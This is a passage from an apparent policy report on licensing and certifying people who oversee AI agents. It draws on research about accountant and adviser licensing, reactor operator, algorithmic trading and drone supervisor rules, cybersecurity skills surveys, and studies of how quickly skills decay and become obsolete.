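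The new arrangement resembles the division suggested earlier for operators, in which an outside body certifies general skills and the employer approves people for a particular system. It is not yet evidence that this division works. A supervisor who urgently needs to fill a post may approve somebody too readily, and the approval is only as reliable as the task used to assess them. But the department could now compare people who qualified through certification with those who qualified through education or training, which was hard to do under Directive 8570. It could give everyone in a role the same practical task, marked by someone outside their unit. People partly choose their own route, so selection would still complicate the result, but the comparison would at least be based on their work.

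## Evidence from licensed occupations

When a state raises its licensing requirements or an exam changes, researchers can compare people who qualified under different rules, although people who fail never practise and so can't be included. Two studies of this kind, on American accountants and investment advisers, give firmer evidence of cause and effect than anything published on cybersecurity certifications. Reactor operators, designers of trading algorithms and drone supervisors also work in regulated jobs and, like overseers of AI agents, supervise automated systems. The requirements they must meet differ sharply from one job to another.

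### An extra year of education for accountants

Only a certified public accountant (CPA) may audit an American public company's financial statements. Candidates must pass a national exam, and they once also needed 120 credit hours of college courses, which usually took four years. Florida raised the requirement to 150 hours in 1983, effectively adding a fifth year, and every other state eventually followed. The profession's national association promised that the change would improve audits. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) tests whether the extra year produced better accountants.

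Economists have two theories about such requirements. One is that investors cannot judge an accountant's work, so a higher standard protects them. The other, which Milton Friedman championed, is that members of a profession use entry requirements to keep out competitors and raise their own incomes. Both theories predict that the requirements reduce the number of accountants, but only the first predicts that those who qualify will be better.

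States adopted the rule in different years, which let Barrios separate its effect from national trends. Suppose a university in a state with the new rule goes from 20 first-time exam candidates to 16, while a similar university in a state without it goes from 20 to 19. The fall at the second university suggests that the first would have lost one candidate anyway, so the rule accounts for the other three, or 15 per cent of the original 20. Barrios's actual estimate, based on university-level records from 1984 to 2004, was also 15 per cent. The method assumes that, without the rule, candidate numbers in both groups of states would have moved together. Barrios made this more plausible by allowing each university its own trend and by accounting separately for a 21 per cent surge in the year before the rule, when people hurried to sit the exam.

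The rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four parts of the exam in one sitting fell by 10 per cent, and the number who failed all four fell by 14 per cent. The difference between these declines could be due to chance. Losing the weakest candidates did little for investors, because the exam would have stopped most of them anyway. The loss of strong candidates did not show in the pass rate. On average, 2.9 candidates per university passed all four parts under the rule, compared with 3.8 without it, but the share who passed was 17 per cent under the rule and 16 per cent without it. A certification body that judged a new entry requirement by its pass rate could therefore miss a loss of strong candidates.

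Barrios collected the LinkedIn profiles of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states to see whether the accountants who did qualify were any better. Barrios compared accountants who were subject to the rule with accountants who were not, matching them by sex and the year they started work. The two groups took about the same time to be promoted or become partners, and stayed about as long with their employers and in public accounting. The job descriptions on the profiles of accountants with the extra year were slightly shorter than the others and no more complex.

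Promotion is an indirect measure of quality, since a firm may promote somebody for bringing in clients. But in the same data, accountants with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without, so the measure can detect some differences between people. Barrios planned the sample to detect changes of roughly 10 to 25 per cent, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

The rule was also a weak version of what its supporters wanted. Candidates could fill the extra hours with a second major or courses outside any degree, and most states did not require more accounting. The exam stayed in place throughout, so the study is not evidence against exams. It does give employers a reason to be sceptical of study-hour requirements for overseers, such as the ten hours a year needed to keep ISACA's AI audit certification active.

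### Exam content and misconduct by investment advisers

In 2010, the qualification exam for American investment advisers changed to include more technical material and less on rules and ethics. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, found that advisers who had passed the earlier version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the later one. The researchers used records of nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019).

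Some firms tolerate misconduct and some towns have more clients who are easy to cheat, so a simple comparison of the two groups could mislead. Kowaleski and colleagues therefore compared advisers with the same employer in the same place and year. For example, two advisers in the same Chicago office in 2014 would share a manager and a local market but have taken different exams if one passed in 2009 and the other in 2011. They would also differ in experience and have entered the profession at different points after the financial crisis, and these differences are the hardest alternative explanations to exclude.

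The researchers conclude that the exam changed what advisers regarded as acceptable, beyond teaching them particular rules or attracting a different sort of person. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and make misconduct more distressing to them. If that is right, studying for an exam can influence behaviour in situations the exam did not cover.

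The result applies only to the part of an overseer's job that depends on deliberate choices, since cheating a client is usually a choice. An exam with more on professional conduct might affect whether operators switch off permission prompts for convenience or report their own mistakes, and whether auditors hold to a finding the client dislikes. It probably wouldn't help an engineer notice a destructive command or an auditor notice a missing set of logs. Less misconduct also doesn't necessarily mean better advice, because the technical questions may have improved advisers' recommendations in ways that misconduct records don't capture.

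A certification body for overseers could run a better-controlled version of this study by randomly assigning half its candidates a syllabus with more on refusing and escalating, and the other half one with more on technical faults. Candidates would need to know their syllabus in advance, since much of any effect would come from preparing for the exam. Employers who plant faults in operators' work could then report which group caught more of the faults and which group bypassed more controls.

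### Reactor operators and a licence for one plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run reactors. According to the NRC, the licence is valid only at the facility where the holder trained and took the tests. A general certificate in AI oversight would not be tied to one workplace in this way.

Applicants first finish the plant's own training programme. Under eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the federal rules for these licences, they must carry out at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or the rate of its nuclear reaction. They can use the reactor itself or a simulator that models the plant's control room and works with its procedures. The exam for a basic licence then consists of 75 multiple-choice questions, a walk through the plant and a demonstration on the plant's simulator, according to NRC's *Licensing Process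 for Operators*. The last two parts make up the operating test, and applicants who fail it can't compensate with a good score on the questions.

Nuclear plants draft about nine in ten operator licensing exams, presumably because they know their equipment best, but the NRC must approve each exam and its examiners give every operating test. With a similar arrangement, outsiders could more easily trust the in-house approvals that NIST suggests for AI operators. The retailer, for example, could write an exam about its order database and have an outsider decide who passed.

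Anyone who fails can reapply after two months. After a second failure the wait is six months, and after each later one it is two years. With each new application, the plant must describe the applicant's extra training. By comparison, ISACA's candidates can try four times in a year without having to show that they have learned more between attempts.

Licensed operators then requalify on a fixed cycle. The regulation, as published by FindLaw, requires a training programme of no more than 24 months, with a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test. To renew their licences, operators must also report roughly how many hours they have run the facility, according to eCFR. Plants that use the NRC's recommended approach to training revise their courses based on how trained staff perform on the job. Most AI certifications lack this step.

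Licensing of reactor operators shows that a regulator can require people to demonstrate skill, year after year, on the equipment they will use. We cannot tell how many accidents the licence prevents, because every commercial reactor has licensed operators and there is no unlicensed group to compare them with. Good plant design, written procedures and several people on each shift also protect the public.

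### Trading algorithms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, applies its requirement to people who develop automated systems, whether or not they operate them. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* requires people at these firms to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm for shares or certain related securities. Anyone who supervises or directs that work day to day must also register. The rule covers automated systems that generate or route orders, but not those that only pass complete orders on to a market.

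To register, new applicants must pass a general exam on the securities industry and another for traders. According to a notice from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, FINRA proposed the rule because firms used algorithms widely and algorithms had become important to the markets. The SEC approved the rule in April 2016. The law firm McDermott reports that registrants must also meet the continuing education requirements for traders.

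The exams test knowledge of trading, not of the firm's algorithm, so a programmer could pass both and still write code that sends the same order a thousand times. But FINRA's approach suits automation that acts too fast for anyone to approve each step. A faulty algorithm may place thousands of orders before a person notices, so most of the protection has to come from decisions made beforehand.

AI agents are moving in this direction as they work for longer between interruptions. At the retailer, a rule like FINRA's would cover whoever decides what the coding agent may access and which actions need approval, but probably not a colleague who corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions. The retailer would have to decide whether a new underlying model was a "significant modification", much as it would under the AI Act.

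### Supervisors of automated drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed to regulate some supervisors of automation without licensing them. Its planned Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, for purposes such as delivering packages and spraying crops. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their load.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for overall safety and staff training, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when necessary. Neither position would require an FAA pilot certificate, even the one for remote pilots. *Part 108 Explained*, from Pilot Institute, a company that sells pilot training, says supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise. Both positions could require a security check,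 including a search of criminal records, so the government might examine supervisors' backgrounds more closely than their skill.

The proposal relies instead on requirements for companies and drones. Manufacturers would build and test drones to industry standards, and the drones would detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. Companies running riskier operations would need an FAA operating certificate, a safety management system and a training programme. The FAA would decide case by case whether to approve requests to fly several drones at once. Companies would also record who was assigned to each flight, the kind of information the US Defense Department lacked about its cyber workforce.

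The rule is not yet final. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, that the final version was still under White House review. The FAA had not published the text of that version when the review began in July, according to Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, so its requirements for supervisors may differ from those proposed.

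An approach that requires little of the supervisor depends on the technology working. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will avoid collisions. If the automatic systems fail, a flight coordinator with modest training has to handle the hardest cases. Oversight of AI agents has the same weakness, because people are left with the decisions that automated checks could not settle.

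### How closely these jobs resemble overseeing AI agents

The table compares the three kinds of automation with AI agents. Its entries are judgements about typical cases, because nobody has measured fault rates on a common scale.

| | Reactor | Trading algorithm | Automated drone | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the system | Changes slowly, under close control | Firms can revise it often | Aircraft meet set standards; software can change | Model, tools and instructions can change within weeks |
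| Frequency of faults | Serious faults are rare | Rare, but one can repeat in seconds | Varies with weather, equipment and communications | Small errors are common, disasters rare |
| Availability of simulators | The rules provide for a simulator of each plant | Firms can replay past market data | Possible; companies would design much of the training | A copy of the working system can serve as one |
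| Clarity of the correct action | Detailed written procedures | Clear when to halt an obvious malfunction, less clear whether a strategy is sound | Often to land, turn back or keep clear | Clear for some emergencies, often unclear for plans and results |
| People to license | Control-room staff | Those primarily responsible at brokerage firms | Supervisors and coordinators, if licensed at all | Potentially anyone who uses an agent at work |

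The greatest obstacle to copying the reactor licence is that AI agents can change much faster than control rooms. A 24-month cycle makes sense when the control room changes little in that time. If the retailer's coding agent received a new model every three months, its operators would work with eight models in one cycle. The NRC has a milder version of this problem with new plants. According to its *Licensing Process for Operators*, the NRC examines operators at these plants before start-up tests are complete, sometimes without a plant or a matching simulator on which to practise control actions.

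Simulators are easier to build for agents than for plants. A plant needs an expensive replica of its control room, but the retailer can copy its website and a sample of its database, then run the actual agent on the copy. The agent may not behave the same way twice, so a fair exam would need recorded runs or several attempts per candidate. The copy also has to simulate the connections that make mistakes dangerous, such as the link to the payment system, and keep the agent from using the real ones.

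Frequent small faults also help employers assess the people who oversee agents. A reactor operator may go a whole career without a serious emergency, so only a simulator can show how that person would respond. An agent makes ordinary errors often enough for the retailer to see regularly which errors each overseer notices. The retailer needs simulation mainly for rare disasters, such as a deleted database.

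Some of an operator's decisions have no clear right answer, which limits how much of the exam could resemble the reactor test. If an agent is deleting live orders, the operator should clearly halt it and restore the backup. But whether to let the agent restructure a table is a matter of judgement on which two experienced engineers might disagree. Auditors of advanced AI face a similar difficulty, because they have few settled methods comparable to the accounting principles that a CPA applies.

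Individual practical exams take so much labour that the number of people examined matters. Suppose 500,000 people in a country supervised agents and each needed one examiner for one day a year. At 200 working days per examiner, the country would need 2,500 full-time examiners. A licence that requires such an exam is practical only for a much smaller group, such as people who supervise agents with access to payment networks or power grids. For most other operators, the FAA's approach of making the company responsible is more practical, provided somebody checks that the company's training works.

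### What licensing costs

The case for licensing is strongest when mistakes harm people who had no say in choosing the practitioner. Investors rely on auditors they did not hire, just as the retailer's customers rely on an engineer they did not choose. An employer that bears only part of the damage may spend too little on competent oversight, and a licensing requirement can force it to spend more.

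The costs of licensing fall first, and unevenly, on people trying to enter the occupation. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, finds that the accountants' rule caused a 13 per cent greater decline in entry among minority candidates than among others. Data on parents' income and financial aid suggest that the expense of the extra year was one cause. Many people now supervise agents without a formal qualification in AI, and an expensive requirement could exclude capable people who have no employer willing to pay for it.

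Existing practitioners can be exempt from new requirements. In the accountants' association, 84 per cent of voting members backed its extra-year rule, which applied only to new members. The voters could gain from having fewer competitors without having to go back to college themselves. AI auditors who help write the rules for future auditors should have to meet any new requirement themselves.

There is less evidence on prices. Barrios cites a theoretical model in which the rule raises audit fees, which helps accountants already in practice and hurts their clients. An earlier version of *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* reported that accountants subject to the rule earned more than others, but the 2021 version says wage data were unavailable. Higher pay would probably raise fees, though neither version measures what clients paid.

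A shortage of people to oversee AI agents could make oversight worse. If a licence requirement cut the number of overseers by 15 per cent and companies ran just as many agents, each overseer would have about 18 per cent more to supervise, or nearly twelve agents instead of ten. If the heavier load reduced the share of faults each person caught from 80 to 75 per cent, licensing would have to improve detection by five percentage points to restore the original level.

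Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?* reports that at least half of American states are creating routes into accounting that require less education and accept experience instead. Other states took decades to follow Florida in adopting the education requirement, and states are now relaxing it more than forty years after Florida began. A licence for overseers of AI agents could easily outlast the systems it was written for, so any law that creates one should set a date on which it lapses unless evidence shows that it has improved overseers' work.

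## Surveys of skills gaps in cybersecurity and AI

A compulsory certification for overseers would work only if enough people could earn it. Nobody appears to have counted the people who can supervise or audit an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity, where professional bodies, training companies and governments regularly ask employers which skills they lack. Nearly every employer reports lacking some skills, but American employers advertised fewer security jobs in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period in any of the previous three years.

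### What employers and professionals report

The largest survey is ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), which 16,029 security staff and managers answered online. The training company SANS and its affiliate GIAC surveyed 947 people, 72 per cent of them security leaders, for *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026). ISACA runs an annual global survey on staffing (ISACA, 2025). The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) uses representative 2024 telephone surveys of businesses, charities and public bodies.

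| Survey | What respondents were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISC2, 2025 | Skills their team needs | 95% had at least one need; 59% had critical or significant needs |
| SANS, 2026 | Whether skills or staff numbers are the greater problem | 60% chose skills, 40% staff numbers |
| SANS, 2026 | Size of the team's skills gap | 13% extreme, 35% moderate, 33% minor, 19% none |
| ISACA, 2025 | Staffing | 55% of teams understaffed; 65% had unfilled posts |
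| UK government, 2025 | Ability to carry out security tasks | 49% of businesses had a gap in basic skills, 30% in advanced ones |

The respondents behind the 60 per cent figure had to choose between two problems, so even a manager with a nearly perfect team had to pick one. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of organisations whose teams lack the right skills, although SANS's press release, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), presents it that way. The question about the size of the gap is more informative. On that question, 48 per cent of organisations had a gap, or 81 per cent if minor gaps are included.

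ISACA published new results in September 2026. Its *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of European IT professionals saw more attacks on their organisations than a year earlier. Mascellino's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of organisations had not run an exercise in responding to an AI incident. The second result is more useful than a rating of skills, because people can usually remember whether an exercise took place. It doesn't show how well the other 29 per cent did in their exercises.

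### Why reported gaps are weak evidence

Survey respondents judge their own teams, and people's ratings of their own AI literacy barely match their test scores. A manager who has never thought about how to supervise an agent won't report lacking the skill, but may report a large gap after learning what it involves. The share of ISC2's respondents with critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 per cent in a year. Security staff are unlikely to have lost that much skill in that time, so either the work became more demanding or people's expectations changed.

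Surveys also define skills gaps differently. Only 5 per cent of ISC2's respondents said their team had no skills needs, but 19 per cent of SANS's respondents said theirs had no gap. A team can be able to do its job and still want to learn more about AI. The UK government separates skills gaps, where staff lack appropriate skills, from skills shortages, where too few people are available to hire. It puts the annual shortfall of people at about 3,800, under 3 per cent of a workforce of 143,000, even though nearly half of businesses struggle with basic tasks such as setting up a firewall. Training more specialists would not necessarily help a small business that doesn't intend to employ one.

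Even within one survey, the wording of a question can change the result a lot. SANS reports that regulation affected hiring at 95 per cent of organisations, but when it asked which regulations had done so, 38 per cent of respondents said none had. Perhaps only people who named a regulation answered the question about the size of its effect. If so, the share among all respondents would be about 59 per cent (0.95 × 0.62).

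Most of the sponsors sell exams or courses, so they benefit from a large gap. SANS reports that 27 per cent of organisations suffered a breach as a result of skills gaps, but this is the respondents' own explanation, and a breach usually has several causes. The British government, which doesn't sell exams, also found widespread gaps, so commercial interest can't explain all of the findings. However, its figures cover ordinary security tasks and include little about AI agents.

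ISC2 used to estimate the global shortage of cybersecurity professionals by comparing the number that respondents said their organisations required with the number at work. It dropped the estimate in 2025 because respondents now considered skills more pressing than staff numbers. The old estimate and the skills findings both depend on what respondents believe they need, so the change made the results no easier to check.

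In the SANS survey, 36 per cent of respondents named budgets as the main obstacle to closing the skills gap and 21 per cent named time, while 17 per cent named a lack of qualified candidates. A certification requirement would not give employers more money, and it might widen the gap if they paid for exams out of the training budget.

### Fewer job advertisements and more demand for AI skills

Job advertisements show whom employers are trying to hire, although one advertisement may lead to several hires or none. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) reports that American employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January to September, 26.4 per cent fewer than a year earlier. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) notes that 2025 was unusually strong and that the fall from 2024 is only about 4 per cent.

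The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of technology and recruitment companies founded by Cisco, found that the share of cybersecurity postings requiring AI skills had doubled across the G7 countries (reported in Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*).

| | CyberSN | AI Workforce Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | G7, including the United States |
| Period | January to September 2026 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
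| Change in all postings | Down 26.4% | Up 9.5% |
| What the AI share counts | Postings that mention AI or machine learning | Postings that require AI skills |
| AI share, compared with a year earlier | 14.6%, from 15.1% | 28.5%, from 14.2% |

Employers can advertise fewer jobs overall while seeking more people with AI skills. If they cut their postings from 1,000 to 736 and the share requiring AI skills rose from 14.2 to 28.5 per cent, the number requiring those skills would rise from 142 to about 210.

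CyberSN's own figures don't fit that explanation. The share of American postings that mention AI hardly changed, so the number that mention it fell from about 48,000 to about 34,000. The two sources can both be right, mainly because they cover different places and their periods overlap for only three months. The American share was also higher by the end, at 20 per cent in September.

The two sources must also be counting differently. The share of advertisements requiring AI skills is nearly twice the share mentioning AI, though it should be smaller, since an advertisement that requires AI skills presumably mentions AI. The consortium may have searched for more terms, used different job sites or included other kinds of jobs. The doubling in the consortium's data is reasonable evidence that the employers it covers increasingly want AI skills, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many such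 jobs exist.

Employers who want AI skills do not necessarily want overseers. When ISC2 asked which AI skills security professionals need, the most common answer, given by 42 per cent, was using AI to detect and respond to threats. Someone can do that well without ever deciding what an agent is allowed to delete. The job of AI security engineer is closer to overseeing agents. American postings for it more than tripled in a year, but Zorz puts the total at only about 2,400, or 1 per cent of all cybersecurity postings. The retailer's search for an operator might not appear in these figures, because the retailer would probably advertise for a software engineer.

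Employers can report a serious skills gap while advertising fewer jobs, since a company that cannot afford a new post may have untrained staff but no vacancy. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that CyberSN's researchers could not tell whether employers need fewer people or are returning to normal hiring after a strong year.

### What professionals say about trusting AI

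ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work. Eighty-two per cent called it very important to establish when to trust AI output, and 80 per cent said the same of knowing when to override it. Few professionals would call either skill unimportant, and these ratings don't measure whether respondents have the skills.

The figures on working time would be more useful to a certification body. Over the previous year, 65 per cent of respondents had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63 per cent had spent more time checking output. These figures support giving such decisions substantial weight in a job task analysis. But the survey covers AI recommendations in general, not the approval of an agent's actions.

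Eighty-nine per cent of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisation. An organisation that acts on thousands of recommendations will almost certainly follow a bad one eventually, so this figure alone is weak evidence of a serious risk. To judge the risk, an employer would need to know how often such outcomes occur and how much damage they do.

Half of respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when a recommendation goes wrong. Another 18 per cent said responsibility was ambiguous or that nobody clearly had it. Certifying staff would not solve that problem, because somebody would still have to decide who is in charge of each system.

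### How many overseers could qualify

In ISC2's 2025 study, 17 per cent of security staff already had an AI qualification and 53 per cent planned to get one, while 22 per cent were learning how to audit the security and integrity of AI systems. These figures give a rough indication of interest in preparing for AI work, but they don't measure how many people would pass a practical exam in oversight.

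Auditors may be especially scarce. Some 28 per cent of British cybersecurity firms reported technical skills gaps in their staff, and audit and assurance was one of the most common gaps. Customers may also struggle to recognise a good auditor. Of the British businesses that outsource some of their security, 23 per cent were not confident they could judge whether their providers offered value for money.

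The British figures also show that a new requirement would depend on people already in work. About 6,000 graduates, 2,500 people from certification and private training, and 600 apprentices enter the country's cybersecurity labour market each year. If Britain required 20,000 certified overseers, filling the posts would take more than two years even if all 9,100 annual entrants became overseers.

Suppose instead that 20,000 existing employees each needed 50 hours to prepare. That would take a million working hours, about as much as 600 full-time employees work in a year. A country could manage that, but small teams would have difficulty sparing their share of the time. Lack of time was one of the main obstacles to training for 60 per cent of SANS's respondents.

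The pool of potential overseers is larger if they don't have to come from cybersecurity. The retailer's engineer is a software developer and its personnel officer knows recruitment, and both know things about their agents' work that a security specialist may not. Requiring an existing security or audit credential, as ISACA's AI audit certification does, would exclude most people like them. A test open to anyone who can do the work would exclude fewer competent people, though it would cost more to run.

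A regulator could estimate the supply of competent overseers by giving a practical exam to a random sample of 200 people who already oversee agents. If 60 per cent passed, the share of all working overseers who could pass would probably be between 53 and 67 per cent. The result would depend on the quality of the exam, but it would still be a better guide to the likely shortage than asking thousands of managers for their opinions of their teams.

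### Junior staff and the work that agents now do

Junior security analysts have traditionally learned by reading alerts and investigating routine incidents until they could recognise normal activity. AI systems now do much of the alert sorting. SANS suggests that fewer people will therefore develop the judgement needed for senior work, but calls this "an emerging hypothesis". Its evidence for job losses is ambiguous. The report's text describes reductions in security analyst roles at 32 per cent of organisations, but the chart behind that figure shows roles whose tasks AI is changing. Only 16 per cent named a smaller workforce among AI's main effects.

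Job advertisements give firmer evidence that entry-level openings are declining. In Britain, the share of postings open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2024. Core cybersecurity postings also fell by a third in 2024, so the number of entry-level advertisements probably halved that year. AI agents can't have caused most of the decline, since few companies used them then. Tight budgets are a likelier cause, and 39 per cent of ISC2's respondents reported a hiring freeze in 2025.

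ISACA found that 29 per cent of organisations trained staff from other fields for security roles in 2025, down from 41 per cent a year earlier. Yet 46 per cent of its respondents said that more than half of their security staff had come from other fields. ASIS International (2024) reports that more than 30 per cent of participants in ISC2's 2024 survey had no entry-level professionals on their teams.

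The more recent evidence on entry-level jobs is mixed. In the consortium's data, senior postings grew by 65 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, while junior postings grew by 5.9 per cent. Among the 856 AI users that ISC2 surveyed, 56 per cent said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, but 53 per cent believed it was creating new ones. Both could be true if companies want fewer people to sort alerts and more to check how an AI system sorted them.

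However, beginners may be poor at the new job. In the coding experiment described earlier, they fixed far fewer hidden defects than advanced programmers. Employers also want experience that newcomers have little chance to get. In a May 2026 Cisco survey, 49 per cent of security leaders named hands-on experience with AI agents among the hardest things to find in entry-level candidates.

The full effect of hiring fewer juniors takes years to appear. Suppose a company hires ten juniors a year, and half stay the five years it takes to become experienced overseers. If it cuts hiring to four a year, it will eventually gain two experienced overseers a year instead of five, but it won't notice the drop until five years after the cut. By then it may have many more agents to supervise.

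A certification that requires years of experience, as ISC2's planned AI certification generally does, would make this worse, because people who can't get a first job can't qualify. A practical exam with no experience requirement would let newcomers show what they had learned in a simulation or an apprenticeship.

Beginners would still need somewhere to learn. The consortium recommends laboratory exercises in which students check and criticise an agent's output, along with more internships and apprenticeships. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency runs a 12-month programme for graduates and career changers that combines technical training with practical work. At the retailer, a new engineer could repair copies of past database failures by hand before reviewing the coding agent's repairs, and do some routine work without the agent each week. This would take up some of the time the agent saves,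 and no trial has yet shown how much practice a beginner needs to become a reliable overseer.

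## How quickly training becomes obsolete

An overseer who was competent on the day of the exam can lose competence in several ways. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of practice. For example, the retailer's engineer may forget how to restore the order database after a year without needing to. Obsolescence is the loss of a skill's value because the system or the task has changed. The engineer might still remember the agent's old permission settings perfectly after a new version has replaced them. People can also lose skill by relying on AI, for instance if the agent now writes all the database code the engineer used to write.

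Forgotten skills and obsolete training need different remedies. Practice restores a forgotten procedure, but only helps if the procedure is still in use. A course on the agent's new features won't help an engineer who can no longer write database code.

### How fast people forget

Studies of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a dangerous link or file, provide some of the best evidence on how long the effects of security training last. Spotting these emails resembles deciding whether to approve an agent's actions, because both involve finding a few harmful items among many harmless ones.

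*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag et al., 2020) studied a German state surveying office that gave all its staff a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Employees then judged 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. Different employees took the test at each interval, so that no one could improve by having taken it before. Their scores (d′) measured how well they told phishing emails from legitimate ones.

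| Time of test | People tested | Average d′ | Share of the initial gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – |
| Directly after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months after | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months after | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months after | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |

The tutorial improved people's judgement without making them noticeably more inclined to call every email phishing. Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the effect had worn off by six months, because scores were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. But the scores at four and six months differ by only 0.15, which could easily be chance in groups this small. A gain that halves every four months would fit the whole table about as well as one that lasts four months and then disappears. Six months is a sensible time for a reminder, though people do not suddenly become incompetent at that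 point.

The researchers also tried short reminders at six months. A video, a text and a set of interactive examples each brought scores back above their pre-tutorial level, while a shortened text did not do so reliably. At twelve months, people who had received one of the three longer reminders averaged between 1.77 and 1.96, compared with 1.55 for a group that had received no reminder. The reminders probably helped, but each reminded group had only 12 to 17 people, so the advantage over no reminder is uncertain.

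*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found no sign that people forgot their training, probably because it had taught them little to begin with. It followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated phishing emails. Everyone had to take an online security course once a year, but people had joined at different times, so some had taken the course much more recently than others when an email arrived. If they had learned something useful and then forgotten it, they would have become more likely to click on bad links as time passed. But the odds of clicking barely changed, multiplying by 0.998 for every extra 30 days since the course (95 per cent interval 0.996 to 1.000).

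Either people remembered the course for the whole year, or it never changed their behaviour much. The study can't conclusively distinguish these explanations because it had no group that had never taken the course. The second seems more likely because a different kind of training achieved little at the same organisation.

In that part of the study, the organisation randomly assigned employees to see either a training page or an error page whenever they clicked on a simulated phishing link. Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Failure rates varied far more by email, from 1.8 per cent for one message to 30.8 per cent for another. Over half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, so many people learned little from them.

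Participants in the German study knew they were looking for phishing, so it tested whether they could recognize it. The hospital study tested whether staff used that ability while busy with other work. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which trained employees did no better than employees who had only received emails warning of consequences for future failures. Some of what fades after a course may therefore be alertness, which a short reminder can restore more cheaply than another course.

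Emergency procedures, such as restoring a database, are closer to the skills that Tatel and Ackerman reviewed in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). They combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on how well people retained skills they had stopped using or seldom used. People lost half their initial gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months, half their gain in speed after about 13 months, and half their gain on measures that mixed the two after 11 months. An employer who times a restoration drill without checking the restored data could therefore miss much of the decline.

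These figures cover only skills that involve physical movement. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the review, excludes multiple-choice tests and spoken descriptions of a procedure. Restoring a database requires typing, but the hard part is knowing what to restore and in which order. The figures are a rough guide to how often operators should rehearse procedures like this one, and a poorer guide to how long operators remain good at judging an agent's plan.

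Tatel also cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they were certified. An operator who has never had to stop a misbehaving agent could similarly have a valid certificate but no recent practice. Refreshing the skill may take more than a short video, because military research found that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore skills such as operating a tank's gun.

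### How fast skills lose their value

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) measured obsolescence by comparing 22.7 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and was absent, or less than a twentieth as common, in 2007. They counted it as obsolete if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and was absent, or about a fifth as common, in 2019.

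In computer and mathematical jobs, 47 per cent of the 2019 advertisements required at least one new skill, compared with under 20 per cent in fields such as education and law. But only about 16 per cent of the 2007 advertisements listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Employers added requirements faster than they dropped old ones, even though the test for an obsolete skill was looser than the test for a new one.

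An advertisement with one obsolete requirement may be mostly up to date. The average advertisement in the data listed nine skills. If each of those 2007 advertisements contained one obsolete skill among nine, less than 2 per cent of the listed skills became obsolete in twelve years. The true share is probably higher, since some advertisements listed several obsolete skills. Advertisements also don't show when a skill changes but keeps the same name. The retailer could advertise for "experience with coding agents" in two successive years and need quite different knowledge each time.

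Obsolete skills included the use of particular products, such as Adobe Flash, once a common tool for web animation. Deming and Noray cite a study which found that demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple announced it would no longer support the product, but programmers' wages did not suffer, because they quickly learned other tools. A certificate in Flash would have become worthless even though its holder was still a good programmer.

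In technology-intensive jobs, advertisements for people with at least 12 years' experience were about as likely to require new skills as those for beginners (about 41 per cent in each case). A certification body would therefore have little reason to excuse the people who have held its certificate longest from renewal. The data end before companies deployed today's agents, so they can't show how quickly overseers' skills become obsolete now.

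### The source of the "half-life of skills"

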